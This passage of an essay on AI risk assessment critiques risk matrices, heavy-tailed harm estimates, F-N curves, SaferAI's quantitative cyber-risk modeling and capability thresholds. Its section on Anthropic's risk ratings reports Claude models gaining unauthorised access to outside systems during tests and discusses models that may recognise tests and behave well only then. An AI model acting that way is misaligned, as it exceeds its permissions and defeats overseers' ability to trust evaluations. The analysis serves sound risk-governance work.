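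Two assessors could agree on all of this and still give different ratings, even if both choose the column closest to the typical outcome. One who treats the median as typical would choose 1,000 deaths and rate the risk low. Another who uses the mean would choose 10,000 deaths and rate it medium, so a department head would have to approve the risk.

The mean is the better choice for directors who care about expected loss, but about 93% of releases would kill fewer people than the mean. Even if the company had records of ten past releases, there would be a 48% chance that none of their death tolls had reached it. Goerlandt and Reniers (2016), in *On the assessment of uncertainty in risk diagrams*, warn that expected values can be very misleading for heavily skewed harms. An average is a good guide when many similar events even out, as a hospital's medication errors do over a year, but a company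 that might cause one disaster or none has too few events for that to happen.

The mean also depends on an exponent that nobody can measure for AI disasters, if they follow this curve at all. The mean is 6 with an exponent of 1.2, 21 with an exponent of 1.05, and infinite with an exponent of 1 or less. The median only rises from 1.8 to 1.9 between the first two exponents. No release can kill more than the world's eight billion people, and capping the death toll there lowers the mean from 11,000 to about 9,000, so almost a fifth of the original figure came from impossible death tolls.

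IEC 31010 seems to offer a way out, because assessors should pair each consequence with its own likelihood. The company could do that for every column:

| Deaths, at least | Chance in the coming year | Rating | Chance × deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | Low | 1.0 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 12,600 | Low | 0.8 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 158,000 | Low | 0.6 |
| 1 million | 1 in 2 million | Below the lowest row | 0.5 |
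| 10 million | 1 in 25 million | Below the lowest row | 0.4 |

Now the choice of column hardly matters, but every cell understates the expected loss. No cell shows more than one expected death a year, the most the directors would accept, while the actual figure is 1/1,000 × 11,000, or 11 deaths a year. The table's figures are too low because the top row counts every release as if it killed exactly 1,000 people, and the bottom row ignores every release that kills fewer than 10 million.

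Weather forecasters have a partial solution. On the warning matrix that Taggart and Wilke redesigned, the forecaster marks one cell in every severity column instead of one in the whole grid. In their example for Sydney, the columns start at 100, 150 and 200 millimetres of rain in 24 hours. A forecaster who sees a 66% chance of more than 100 millimetres marks "likely" (40% to 70%) in the first column, fills in the other two and issues the highest resulting warning, which is orange. Two forecasters with the same probabilities therefore always issue the same warning, which vaguer categories would not guarantee.

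An AI company that copied this design would at least have to consider the worst column, which an assessor who picks one "typical" outcome can skip. But it shouldn't copy the last step, because the highest rating in the pathogen table is still low even though the expected loss is 11 times the directors' limit. It would be better to show the directors the whole row of marks and calculate the expected loss separately.

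### The chance that the analysis is wrong

All of those figures assume that the assessors' reasoning is correct. Suppose they produce a careful argument that a disaster with 10 million deaths has a probability of 1 in a million a year. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is only the probability if the argument is sound. Let X mean that the catastrophe happens and A mean that the argument is sound, and read the vertical bar as "given". Then

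P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

If the argument has a 1% chance of containing a serious flaw, and the yearly risk would be 1% in that case, the total is

(0.000001 × 0.99) + (0.01 × 0.01) ≈ 0.0001

That is about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times the assessors' figure, and 99% of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. The expected loss rises from 10 deaths a year to about 1,010. On the company's matrix, the rating goes from medium to high, so the board has to make the decision instead of a department head.

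The formula also applies to claims that a disaster is impossible. Such a claim means only that P(X|A) is zero, which leaves the second half of the formula. The earlier example of tests that might miss a dangerous ability was such a case.

A 1% chance of a serious flaw is a reasonable assumption. Ord and colleagues cite an analysis of biomedical papers, which estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if every journal faced as much scrutiny as the top ones. They treat this as a minimum for the share of papers that are flawed, because many flawed papers are never retracted. Simple arithmetic also goes wrong, even when lives depend on it. Hospital staff make dose errors in about 1% to 2% of drug administrations.

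To make the chance of a flaw easier to estimate, Ord and colleagues split it into parts. An argument is sound if its background theory is adequate (T), the specific model built on that theory is adequate (M), and the calculations are correct (C):

P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C)

For the AI company, the theory might be that an AI system that fails every laboratory task in a test can't help anyone make a weapon. The model describes how an attack could unfold, and the calculation is the arithmetic. If the company is 98% confident in the theory, 95% in the model and 99% in the calculation, the argument has a 92% chance of being sound. If the yearly risk is 1% when the argument is unsound, the total yearly risk is about 1 in 1,300. These confidence levels sound high, but they can't support an estimate near 1 in a million.

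Ord and colleagues accept that, in general, a flaw in an argument could mean the true risk is lower just as well as higher, but not when the estimated probability is tiny. If an argument puts the risk at 1 in a million, nearly every alternative is higher. If it puts the risk at 10%, an error could go either way, and the correction is usually too small to matter.

A more serious difficulty is that nobody knows P(X|not A), the yearly risk given a flaw. If it were 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 100, the total would be about 1.1 in a million and the original estimate would be nearly right. The company can't get this figure from the formula, but to use the formula, assessors must state how high the risk could be if they are wrong, and a matrix has nowhere to record that.

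Physicists faced the same problem with the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva that some people feared might create a dangerous black hole. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰. The physics behind that figure may well be right, but nobody can be sure enough of an argument to put its chance of error anywhere near 10⁻⁴⁰. A careful outsider therefore shouldn't use that figure as the probability of the disaster.

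Critics worry that this reasoning would prohibit almost everything, since any argument could be flawed and someone can always imagine a large enough disaster. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that the objection isn't relevant to AI, where the claimed probabilities of disaster are far from tiny. That answers the objection for AI as a whole, but not for a company that thinks its own product adds very little to the risk.

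Such a company can reduce the chance of error by finding a second, independent argument. If each argument has a 1% chance of a flaw, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000, and the total risk in the first example falls to about 2 in a million. Two teams that rely on the same tests of the same model do not have independent arguments, because a flaw in the tests would affect both.

### Marking how much the assessors know

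Two risks can sit in the same cell even though one estimate comes from thousands of past cases and the other from an afternoon's discussion. In 2013, the risk researcher Terje Aven proposed that a risk diagram should show how strong the knowledge behind each estimate is. As Goerlandt and Reniers describe it, each risk gets a probability, a range that should contain the consequence 90% of the time if the event happens, and a vertical bar whose length shows the strength of knowledge behind both. A later version replaced the bars with bubbles of different sizes, which are easier to read on a flat page. Aven designed the marks for a diagram with continuous axes, but a company could add them to the cells of a matrix.

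The strength of knowledge depends on four conditions. Knowledge is strong if the assumptions are very reasonable, there is plenty of reliable data, experts broadly agree, and the phenomena are well understood, with models that predict accurately. It is weak if any of these conditions clearly fails, for example because there are no data or the experts disagree, and medium in all other cases.

The mark means that the estimate could change a lot with more evidence, not that the risk is larger. A likelihood of 1 in 1,000 based on 100,000 past cases will hardly change next month, while the same figure based on five opinions might change tenfold. In the second case, it may be worth delaying a release to learn more, or adding safeguards that work whichever estimate is right. If the assessors have already raised the likelihood to allow for a flawed argument, the directors shouldn't raise it again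 because of the mark.

Goerlandt and Reniers like the idea but find the categories ambiguous. They list the 16 possible combinations of good and poor ratings for four types of evidence (assumptions, data, expert judgement and models). Under the original wording, 14 of the 16 could count as either medium or weak. A stricter wording removes the ambiguity but makes all 14 medium, so the mark rarely distinguishes one risk from another.

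The problem is worse for catastrophic AI harms because nearly all of them fail every condition. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a field in which people dispute both the structure of the scenarios and the values of the key parameters, which is close to the definition of deep uncertainty. Specialists and forecasters also disagree about extinction. In a register of forty AI catastrophes, every entry would probably have a short bar. Directors would learn that they should distrust the whole list, but not which entries to investigate first.

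Goerlandt and Reniers' own version would help more. It gives each type of evidence its own traffic light, and it can show the evidence for the probability separately from the evidence for the consequence. A judgement gets the best rating if more than 75% of peers support it and the worst if fewer than 25% do. In shipping, their field, engineers can simulate the effects of a collision much better than they can predict how often collisions will happen. The pathogen risk is probably similar, because epidemiologists have models of how a disease spreads, but the company has very little evidence about how many people will try to release a pathogen.

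They also adopt Aven's method for testing assumptions. Assessors list the main assumptions behind an estimate, judge how far the result could shift if each proved wrong, and mark on the diagram the assumption that could shift it most. This may be the most useful mark for an AI company, because the whole rating often depends on a single assumption about what the model can't do.

When a harm is heavy-tailed, a 90% range can leave out most of the expected harm. For the pathogen, the range runs from about 1,050 to 15,200 deaths. Only 5% of releases would kill more than 15,200 people, but those releases account for 76% of the expected deaths. The company should therefore also state the chance of exceeding some much higher death toll.

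### Anthropic's "low" rating

A real rating shows what such marks could add. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes risk reports that rate several threats with words such as "low". One threat is misalignment in high-stakes settings, which could lead a model to act against its developer's intentions and contribute to a catastrophe. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) called the risk "very low, but not fully negligible". In August 2026 the company raised its rating from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) links the change to recent incidents in which Anthropic's models carried out cyberattacks during tests.

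The rating rests on a series of verbal claims. For example, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is "very unlikely". It bases this on four claims, drawn from earlier models, deliberately bad training processes, the way the current models were trained, and tests of their alignment. Each claim alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Combining them into "very unlikely" makes sense if they could fail independently. But a model that can recognise a test might behave well in the alignment assessment, and an earlier model might have done the same. Two of the four claims would then fail for the same reason. Anthropic lists models' awareness of being tested among the limitations of its case.

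METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, reviewed the rating in October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that "low" was their best guess for the models Anthropic had in July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because the safeguards or alignment training had been shown to work. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

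That last doubt about detection matters more than it may seem to. Suppose a reader starts with a 10% belief that the risk is actually high. If the company's methods produce a "low" rating 95% of the time when the risk is low, and only 5% of the time when it is high, a "low" rating should cut that belief to about 0.6%. If the methods would also miss a high risk 60% of the time, the belief falls only to about 6.6%:

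(0.1 × 0.6) ÷ (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.95) ≈ 0.066

These percentages are invented because METR published no such figures. But the calculation shows how a reviewer can agree with a rating while giving little weight to the evidence for it.

METR (2026) had raised a related concern in its March review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It disagreed mainly about whether the alignment tests were sensitive enough, given that models may detect that they are being tested.

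Jurkovic and colleagues describe METR's October review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, although it made no redactions and the conclusions didn't change. In Ord and colleagues' terms, the review checked whether the first argument is sound rather than providing a second, independent one. METR's agreement therefore adds less confidence than agreement from a separate assessment would.

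The single word "low" left out the strength of the evidence and the reason for the rating. Had the rating been "low, on weak evidence, mainly because these models lack the necessary abilities", readers would have known to stop relying on it once models gained those abilities.

### How ratings go out of date

A risk that is low because the safeguards are good might stay low when the company releases a better model, but if it is low because the current model isn't capable enough, the low rating becomes less reliable with each improvement.

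METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. If an assessor had used the old rate to predict that a dangerous ability would arrive in a year, it would arrive in six months at double that rate, and a rating due for annual review would be wrong for half the year.

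The effect on a matrix depends on how closely likelihood follows capability. If each row covers a tenfold range, a risk whose likelihood doubles every four months moves up a row in about 13 months, and one that doubles every two months does so in less than seven. The likelihood could also stay flat for years and then jump when models pass some level of skill. Anthropic's report includes sudden changes as models grow larger in its list of limitations. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, says she thinks it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even for a few months ahead, because AI systems that improve AI research could suddenly become far more capable.

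Reviews also take time. Anthropic's August report covered models as of 15 July, and METR's review of the misalignment rating appeared 97 days after that date. By then Anthropic had released a newer model, Opus 5. A reader who saw METR's agreement in October could easily have assumed it applied to the models then on sale.

Sometimes a rating stays the same while the evidence for it gets weaker. Anthropic kept the risk from automated AI research at "low" in August, but ai.rud.is reports that it did so with noticeably less conviction because its best tests had saturated, meaning that models scored too close to the maximum for the tests to show how much better a new model was. On Aven's diagram, the risk would have stayed in place while its bar got shorter. A diagram without bars would not show the change.

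In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The threshold exists to give people time to prepare, so failing to notice that it had been crossed could leave them with less time, even if the risk rating was correct.

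A rating can also be out of date on the day it is published if relevant evidence exists that nobody has found. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. The scan missed a set of transcripts containing the fourth case, which happened in January 2026. Anthropic discovered that case only in August, so it did not know about the incident when it gave the "very low" rating in its February report.

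Some assessments state when they apply. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* on four AI companies gives an assessment window of 16 February to 16 March 2026. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic's pilot report claimed to cover future models only within a specified scope. A scope is better than a date alone because a rating can become outdated before its date passes. The AI company from the earlier examples could mark its pathogen rating "valid until a model completes any of these five laboratory tasks". An engineer who saw a model complete one would then know that the rating had lapsed.

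### Checking ratings when nothing has happened

Forecasters usually judge their ratings by comparing them with events. Taggart and Wilke designed their revised matrix to allow this, with scoring rules that give forecasters the best expected score when they mark the cells that match their honest probabilities. For example, suppose a forecaster should issue a warning whenever the chance of extreme rain is at least 10%. A simple rule of this type gives 1 penalty point for a false alarm and 9 for a missed event. If the chance is 20%, the average penalty is 0.8 points for warning and 1.8 for staying silent, so the forecaster should warn. If the chance is 5%, the penalties are 0.95 and 0.45, so the forecaster should stay silent. The two penalties are equal at 10%.

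Nobody can score a forecast of "significant impacts" without first agreeing on clear categories for what counts as significant. Taggart and Wilke note that the UK Met Office reviews its impact-based warnings subjectively and that a recent attempt at more objective checks ran into difficulties. These difficulties arose even though the Met Office issues warnings frequently and sees the weather afterwards.

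For a rare catastrophe, the same scoring rule usually favors the wrong assessor. Suppose an AI company wants a warning whenever the yearly chance of disaster is at least 1 in 100,000, so the penalty is 1 point for a false alarm and 99,999 for a miss. The true chance is 1 in 1,000, so one assessor is right to warn every year and another is wrong never to warn. There is a 99% chance that ten years pass without a disaster (0.999¹⁰), in which case the first assessor loses 10 points and the second loses none. The rule favors the first assessor on average only because the average includes years with a disaster, and the company can't wait for a disaster to learn which assessor to trust.

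A rating can still be meaningful when the probability behind it is poorly known. *Big Bang, Low Bar* argues that imprecise and contested probabilities are a normal part of managing risk. The engineers who worried about the space shuttle *Challenger* before it broke apart in 1986 had no large statistical trials to draw on. When doing nothing is itself a choice, people have to work with rough estimates. This is a good reason to make an estimate, but not to present it with the same confidence as a tested one.

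A company can check the steps that lead to the estimate. For example, it can have staff make 100 realistic attempts at misuse and count how many its monitoring catches. If it catches all 100, the true miss rate for attempts like those is probably below 3%. Anthropic's search for further incidents was a check of this kind. After the first scan missed a case, the company widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents, with no others of similar or worse severity. This is decent evidence that such incidents were rare in its records, but it doesn't show how a more capable model would behave.

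Outsiders can repeat these checks only if they see the evidence. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in its assessment of AI research, and METR adds that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Pip White, who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, defended the redactions in a letter to a UK parliamentary committee, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). White argued that the information could speed up other developers, but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify. To Cotra, the more basic problem is that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise to verify or disprove. If a company calls the risk "low" without saying what evidence would show otherwise, more access wouldn't help much.

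The company can break its pathogen estimate into claims precise enough to test: which laboratory tasks the model can complete, what share of misuse attempts the filter stops, and how quickly staff respond to an alert. It still has to judge how often an attempt that gets past the filter and staff would end in mass death. It should report that judgement as a separate number, so that anyone who disagrees can replace it and recalculate the rating.

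## What distributions, causal models and capability thresholds offer instead

The pathogen risk didn't fit in one cell because a release could kill a thousand people or several million. IEC 31010 lists two types of graph that can show the whole range, S-curves and F-N diagrams. Both need probabilities as input, so a company also needs a way to estimate them or a way to decide without them.

### Curves instead of cells

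An S-curve shows the chance that a harm stays at or below each possible size. Subtracting that chance from 1 gives the chance that the harm exceeds that size. Drawing the curve requires a full probability distribution, which can come from past data, a simulation or expert judgement. Directors can then use the curve to find the chance of more than 10,000 deaths, or more than a million, without anyone having to pick a typical outcome first.

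A cumulative probability curve suits losses that occur every year better than it suits rare catastrophes. If the chance of a release is 1 in 1,000 a year, the curve for yearly deaths starts at 99.9% at zero deaths, so every outcome the directors care about lies in the top 0.1% of the graph.

An F-N diagram avoids this with logarithmic axes. It plots F, the yearly frequency of events that kill at least N people, against N. For the pathogen, which kills at least 1,000 people if anyone releases it,

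F(N) = 0.001 × (1,000 ÷ N)^1.1

On logarithmic axes, this is a straight line that falls from 1 in 1,000 a year at 1,000 deaths to 1 in 25 million a year at 10 million deaths. Users usually draw their limit as another straight line on the same graph. If the directors accept one expected death a year from events of any given size, their line is F = 1 ÷ N. A steeper line would clearly express an aversion to large disasters, because a disaster ten times larger would have to be more than ten times rarer.

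The pathogen touches the directors' line at 1,000 deaths and runs below it everywhere else, so it passes. Yet its expected toll is 11 deaths a year. Expected deaths equal the area under the F-N curve on ordinary axes, and a long curve can stay under the line while covering a large area. A risk that followed the line exactly from 1,000 deaths to eight billion would have an expected toll of

1 + ln(8,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 17 deaths a year

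A company should therefore calculate the area as well as checking the line.

F-N curves have a major advantage over ratings because they can be added together. The frequency of events with at least 10,000 deaths is the sum of the frequencies of such events from each pathway, as long as no event is counted twice. Splitting a disaster into 250 scenarios therefore doesn't change the total curve.

Both graphs can look more precise than they are. IEC 31010 warns that an S-curve can suggest more accuracy than the data support, and that past data reveal little about rare, extreme events. If the pathogen's exponent could be anywhere from 1.05 to 1.2, and the chance of a release could be ten times higher or lower than the estimate, then the frequency of 10 million deaths could be anything from 1 in 1.6 million a year to 1 in 630 million. A single line on the diagram hides this roughly 400-fold range,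 which a band would show. An F-N diagram also leaves out harms other than deaths, such as the collapse of political order.

### Six steps from a benchmark score to an expected loss

SaferAI, a research organisation, has made the most detailed attempt to produce such numbers for AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) sets out a six-step method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) applies it to cyberattacks.

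The method starts by choosing scenarios, each combining an attacker, a target and a type of attack. Published lists of all three gave 560 possible combinations. The researchers cut these to nine, favouring attacks that have been common, seem realistic and would probably benefit from AI. The nine range from an amateur who diverts invoice payments to a state that steals missile designs.

Next, they break each scenario into factors:

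expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

They divide the chance of success further, using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of 14 aims that attackers pursue, such as getting into a network or gaining administrator rights. An attack succeeds only if every necessary step does, and each step's probability assumes that the previous one worked. Small improvements across the steps can therefore add up. If an attack has five steps with a 60% chance each, it succeeds about 8% of the time (0.6⁵). If AI raises the chance of each step to 80%, the attack succeeds about 33% of the time.

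The third step is to set a baseline value for every factor, assuming attackers get no real help from AI. The researchers took these values from incident reports, case studies and security companies' data, and an expert reviewed each model. To test the review, they secretly falsified three of the 12 probabilities they sent to one expert, who objected to all three. This result is encouraging, but the test involved one person and a type of crime he knew well.

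They then link each factor to a benchmark. Cybench consists of puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench consists of real software flaws for which companies paid rewards. The researchers rank the tasks by difficulty and measure a model's ability by the hardest task it can solve.

Experts link AI ability to harm by estimating what each factor's value would be if attackers had an AI system that could solve every task up to a given difficulty. They give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies in between. They can revise their answers after a group discussion. Nine of the 43 experts the team approached took part, and they covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small firms. Each had to make about 50 estimates per round. SaferAI's post *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* puts the cost at $10,000 and the time at eight weeks.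 For the other eight scenarios, an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, played five invented experts.

In the last step, a computer fits a distribution to each estimate and runs a Monte Carlo simulation. It picks an expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's distributions, multiplies them and repeats the process many times. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the mean of each distribution is

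(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6

If the most likely number of attackers is 200 but the fitted range runs from 100 to 1,500, the mean is 400. An expert's uncertainty can therefore double an estimate even if the best guess stays the same.

### What the nine cybercrime models produced

In seven of the nine scenarios, expected damage was higher with the best AI of late 2025 than without AI. It rose most for invoice fraud by amateurs. Expected damage was higher still with a hypothetical AI system that could solve every task in both benchmarks. In some scenarios the increase came mostly from AI bringing in more attackers, and in others mostly from AI making attacks more likely to succeed or more damaging.

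The estimates were very uncertain. In Murray and colleagues' comparison for the ransomware scenario, human and simulated experts gave similar probabilities, differing by 6% on average and never by more than 15%. But for quantities such as the number of attackers, the simulated experts' figures were up to 70% lower. These differences multiplied, so the human experts' estimates of the overall increase in risk were sometimes more than ten times as large. In the results based on human estimates, more than three-quarters of the simulation runs gave a figure below the mean, because a minority of very high figures pulled the mean up.

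Expected damage fell in two scenarios, espionage by a leading state and ransomware attacks on large firms. The simulated experts argued that current AI tools would sometimes mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. However, Murray and colleagues also traced the falls to the experts' ranges, which were often narrower and more symmetrical than those in the baseline. In the earlier example, a most likely value of 200 attackers with a range from 150 to 250 lowers the mean from 400 to 200. In the model, AI would appear to have halved the number of attackers, although nobody had changed their best guess. The two falls are therefore poor evidence that AI hinders spies or ransomware gangs.

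The link to the benchmarks is also rough. The best BountyBench result at the time came from an AI agent that had solved five tasks, ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st from easiest to hardest. The researchers added these ranks to get 113, then took as many tasks as they could, starting from the easiest, without the sum of their ranks exceeding 113. This gave them the first 14 tasks, whose ranks add up to 105. The simulated experts then estimated the harm from an AI system that could solve all 14, although the real agent had solved only two of them.

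Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions, which seems right, but the comparisons within a scenario are more useful. According to *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, ransomware attackers without AI were more likely to fail at gaining administrator rights than at moving from one machine to another, while attackers with late-2025 AI were more likely to fail at moving between machines. A security team could use that finding to decide what to strengthen next, even if the estimate of total damage were wrong by a factor of ten. The team would need to update the model often, though, because its capability scale stops at an AI system that solves every task, and any more capable system would get the same estimate.

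### Where the method fails for catastrophes

The simulation's output shows the spread of expert opinion about average yearly damage, but actual damage can vary far more from year to year. Suppose every expert is sure that an attack has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, so the output would be a narrow spike at $1 billion. A director could easily conclude that the company faces a steady, predictable loss, when the attack would actually cause $1 trillion in damage about once every 1,000 years and none in the other years.

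Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably underestimates risks with extreme tails, and they recommend modelling those tails separately. Nearly all the risk of a catastrophe is in the tail, so a company would have to do this modelling before the method was of much use. Murray and colleagues also note that decision-makers may prefer the probability of exceeding a given level of harm, which an F-N diagram shows.

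The factors also tend to rise together. Suppose an expert thinks it equally likely that AI will be weak, with 100 attackers who each have a 1% chance of success, or strong, with 1,000 attackers who each have a 10% chance. The expected number of successes is the average of 1 and 100, or 50.5. A simulation that draws the two factors independently gives the average number of attackers times the average chance of success, which is 550 × 5.5%, or about 30. Modelling such links requires more estimates. As Jackson and colleagues point out in their paper on a workshop with 22 experts, five factors have 10 pairs that might be related, and ten have 45.

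They compare the method with another proposal, by some of the same researchers, which also uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked events in which each event's probability depends on the events that lead to it. The network represents attackers, defences and safeguards together instead of following individual attacks, and estimates the probability that a threat will cross a limit set in advance. It can show shared causes that a list of separate scenarios would leave out. But an event with ten yes-or-no causes needs up to 1,024 probabilities (2¹⁰), and a standard network can't include feedback, such as defenders responding to an attack and attackers then changing their methods.

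Both proposals cover only the scenarios that someone has thought of. Workshop participants suggested that many current estimates are lower bounds. A lower bound can show that a risk is too high but not that it is acceptable, which is usually what a company needs to know before a release.

Loss of control is the hardest case. Murray and colleagues want their method to cover it, but an AI company following the six steps would have no attackers to count, because the model itself would be the actor. The baseline without AI is zero, so multiplying it can't give a useful estimate. Benchmarks measure what a model can do, but this risk also depends on what it would try to do. Loss of control has no equivalent of the MITRE catalogue, so the company would have to make its own list of the steps leading to it, and without past cases it couldn't judge whether the list was complete. The method's developers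 seem to accept this. In the comments on *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, they describe their approach to loss of control as very different and more qualitative.

Biological weapons fall in between. Past attacks are few, but Murray and colleagues note that their absence in recent years sets an upper limit on the baseline. That limit is loose. Thirty years without an attack, for example, would rule out only yearly rates above about 10%, at 95% confidence, and would be no evidence about attackers who have help from AI.

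As with ratings, no one can check the final numbers against past catastrophes, but Jackson and colleagues suggest partial checks. Researchers could run a trial in which some novices attempt one step of an attack with AI and others without it, then compare the results with the model's estimate for that step. They could also vary each input to see which changes the final numbers most. Both checks are worth doing, though neither would reveal a pathway the model leaves out.

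### False precision and hidden guesses

One objection to multiplying ten guesses is that the result only looks scientific. Some workshop participants held a version of this view, and Jackson and colleagues warn that extra detail can give a "false sense of accuracy" when the data are poor. How far off the product is depends on how the errors in the estimates are related. If ten estimates are each typically wrong by a factor of two, and the errors are independent, the product is typically wrong by a factor of about nine (2^√10). If all ten are wrong in the same direction because every expert has overestimated AI in the same way, the product is wrong by a factor of 1,024.

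But a matrix relies on these guesses too. An assessor who chooses "unlikely" for the pathogen risk has to judge how many people will try, how many will get past the safeguards and how many of those will succeed. The matrix records only the conclusion, so if one assessor says 1 in 1,000 and another says 1 in 100,000, it can't show why they differ. If they wrote down the factors, they might find that they agree about the safeguards but differ a hundredfold on how many people will try. Murray and colleagues give this as a main reason for publishing uncertain numbers.

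They also appeal to the history of nuclear power. According to *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, when the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission began its first large probabilistic study of reactor accidents, an adviser asked, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" Critics attacked the results after they were published in 1975, and the commission partly rejected them in 1979. Yet the study had found that seemingly minor faults contributed more to the risk than the dramatic failures regulators had worried about, and the 1979 Three Mile Island accident began with faults of that kind.

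This is a good reason to start before the method is ready, but a weaker reason to trust the totals, because reactor engineers had failure rates for many parts and soon had a real accident to learn from. An AI company might reasonably publish the factors, round the total to the nearest power of ten and give a range. It should show its directors the whole range, even if that spans five rows of the matrix.

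A commenter on SaferAI's post accepted the use of numbers but objected to estimating each step separately, arguing that asking experts directly about the total yearly damage would probably give better answers. An expert who thinks about the total can allow for effects that a fixed formula omits, such as more criminals taking up an attack once it becomes profitable, or firms spending more on defence as losses grow. The developers replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and that people who answer a broad question may each imagine a different scenario. They cited older research in favour of breaking estimates down, but accepted that it might not apply here. The commenter answered that if experts agree on every step and still disagree about the total, using the organisers' formula only hides the disagreement.

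Both approaches have merit, and a company can ask experts to estimate both the probability of each step and the total probability. If the step estimates imply a 1 in 100,000 chance but the same experts put the total at 1 in 1,000, something is missing from the model or the experts haven't thought through their answer. Learning either would be more useful than a single rating. The developers say they would like to make this comparison but have lacked the time and money.

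### Thresholds without probabilities

Many developers use capability thresholds, which don't require them to estimate the probability of harm. A company names a dangerous ability, chooses a test for it, and decides in advance which safeguards a given score will trigger. It can run the test before releasing a model.

The main weakness of capability thresholds is that they measure a source of harm rather than the harm itself. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes capability scores as inputs to a risk model rather than its output. Directors can't tell from a passed test whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough, because nobody has stated how large the risk is.

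Thresholds can also miss abilities that matter in combination. Suppose an attack has four steps, and a novice without AI has a 10% chance of completing each one. A company adds safeguards if its model raises the novice's chance of completing any step to 50%.

| | Chance at each step | Chance of the whole attack | Increase | Crosses the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 10%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 0.01% | None | No |
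| Model A | 60%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 0.06% | 6 times | Yes |
| Model B | 45%, 45%, 45%, 45% | 4.1% | 410 times | No |

Model B is about 68 times as dangerous as model A in this scenario, but only model A triggers the safeguards. The company could fix this by testing the whole attack at once, if that were safe, or by multiplying the probabilities of success at each step, as Murray and colleagues do.

Capability thresholds can also be worded too vaguely. One of OpenAI's, quoted in *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, is whether a model can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats. Two honest testers could disagree about what is meaningful, and a company under pressure to release a model could persuade itself that a borderline result fell short. A numerical threshold would help, but someone would have to choose the number. GovAI's *Estimating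 Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs*, a technical report meant to provide a baseline for assessing AI risk, notes that it is unclear where to draw the line for cybercrime, for example at a 10% increase. Cybercrime costs hundreds of billions of dollars a year, so a 10% increase would mean tens of billions more, and it would be hard to detect because ransom payments and other costs vary widely from year to year.

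A rough risk model can supply the missing number. The directors accept one expected death a year, and a release would kill 11,000 people on average. Suppose ten people a year try to misuse the model for this purpose and the safeguards stop 99% of them. On average, 0.1 attempts a year get through. If p is the chance that such an attempt ends in a release, then

0.1 × p × 11,000 ≤ 1, so p ≤ 1 in 1,100

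The company can set its threshold at the level of ability where experts think p would exceed 1 in 1,100. The threshold is no more certain than the guesses behind it, but everyone can see what those guesses are. If monitoring shows that 100 people a year are trying, the company knows it has to tighten the limit on p tenfold.

Touzet and colleagues looked at nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines, and found that all five combine firm guarantees against unacceptable events with estimates of the remaining risk. They recommend the same for AI, but point out that guarantees are harder to make. Engineers can guarantee some properties of a reactor because they designed its parts, while developers train an AI model on data and can't fully explain how it works. A capability threshold is therefore a fixed rule about when to act, and falls well short of guaranteeing that the action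 will be enough.

### Choosing when nobody agrees on the probabilities

Under deep uncertainty, the directors can instead look for an option with an acceptable outcome whichever view is correct. Suppose the AI company has a model that would speed up medical research but might help people make weapons. The table shows the expected lives saved each year, minus lives lost, for three options.

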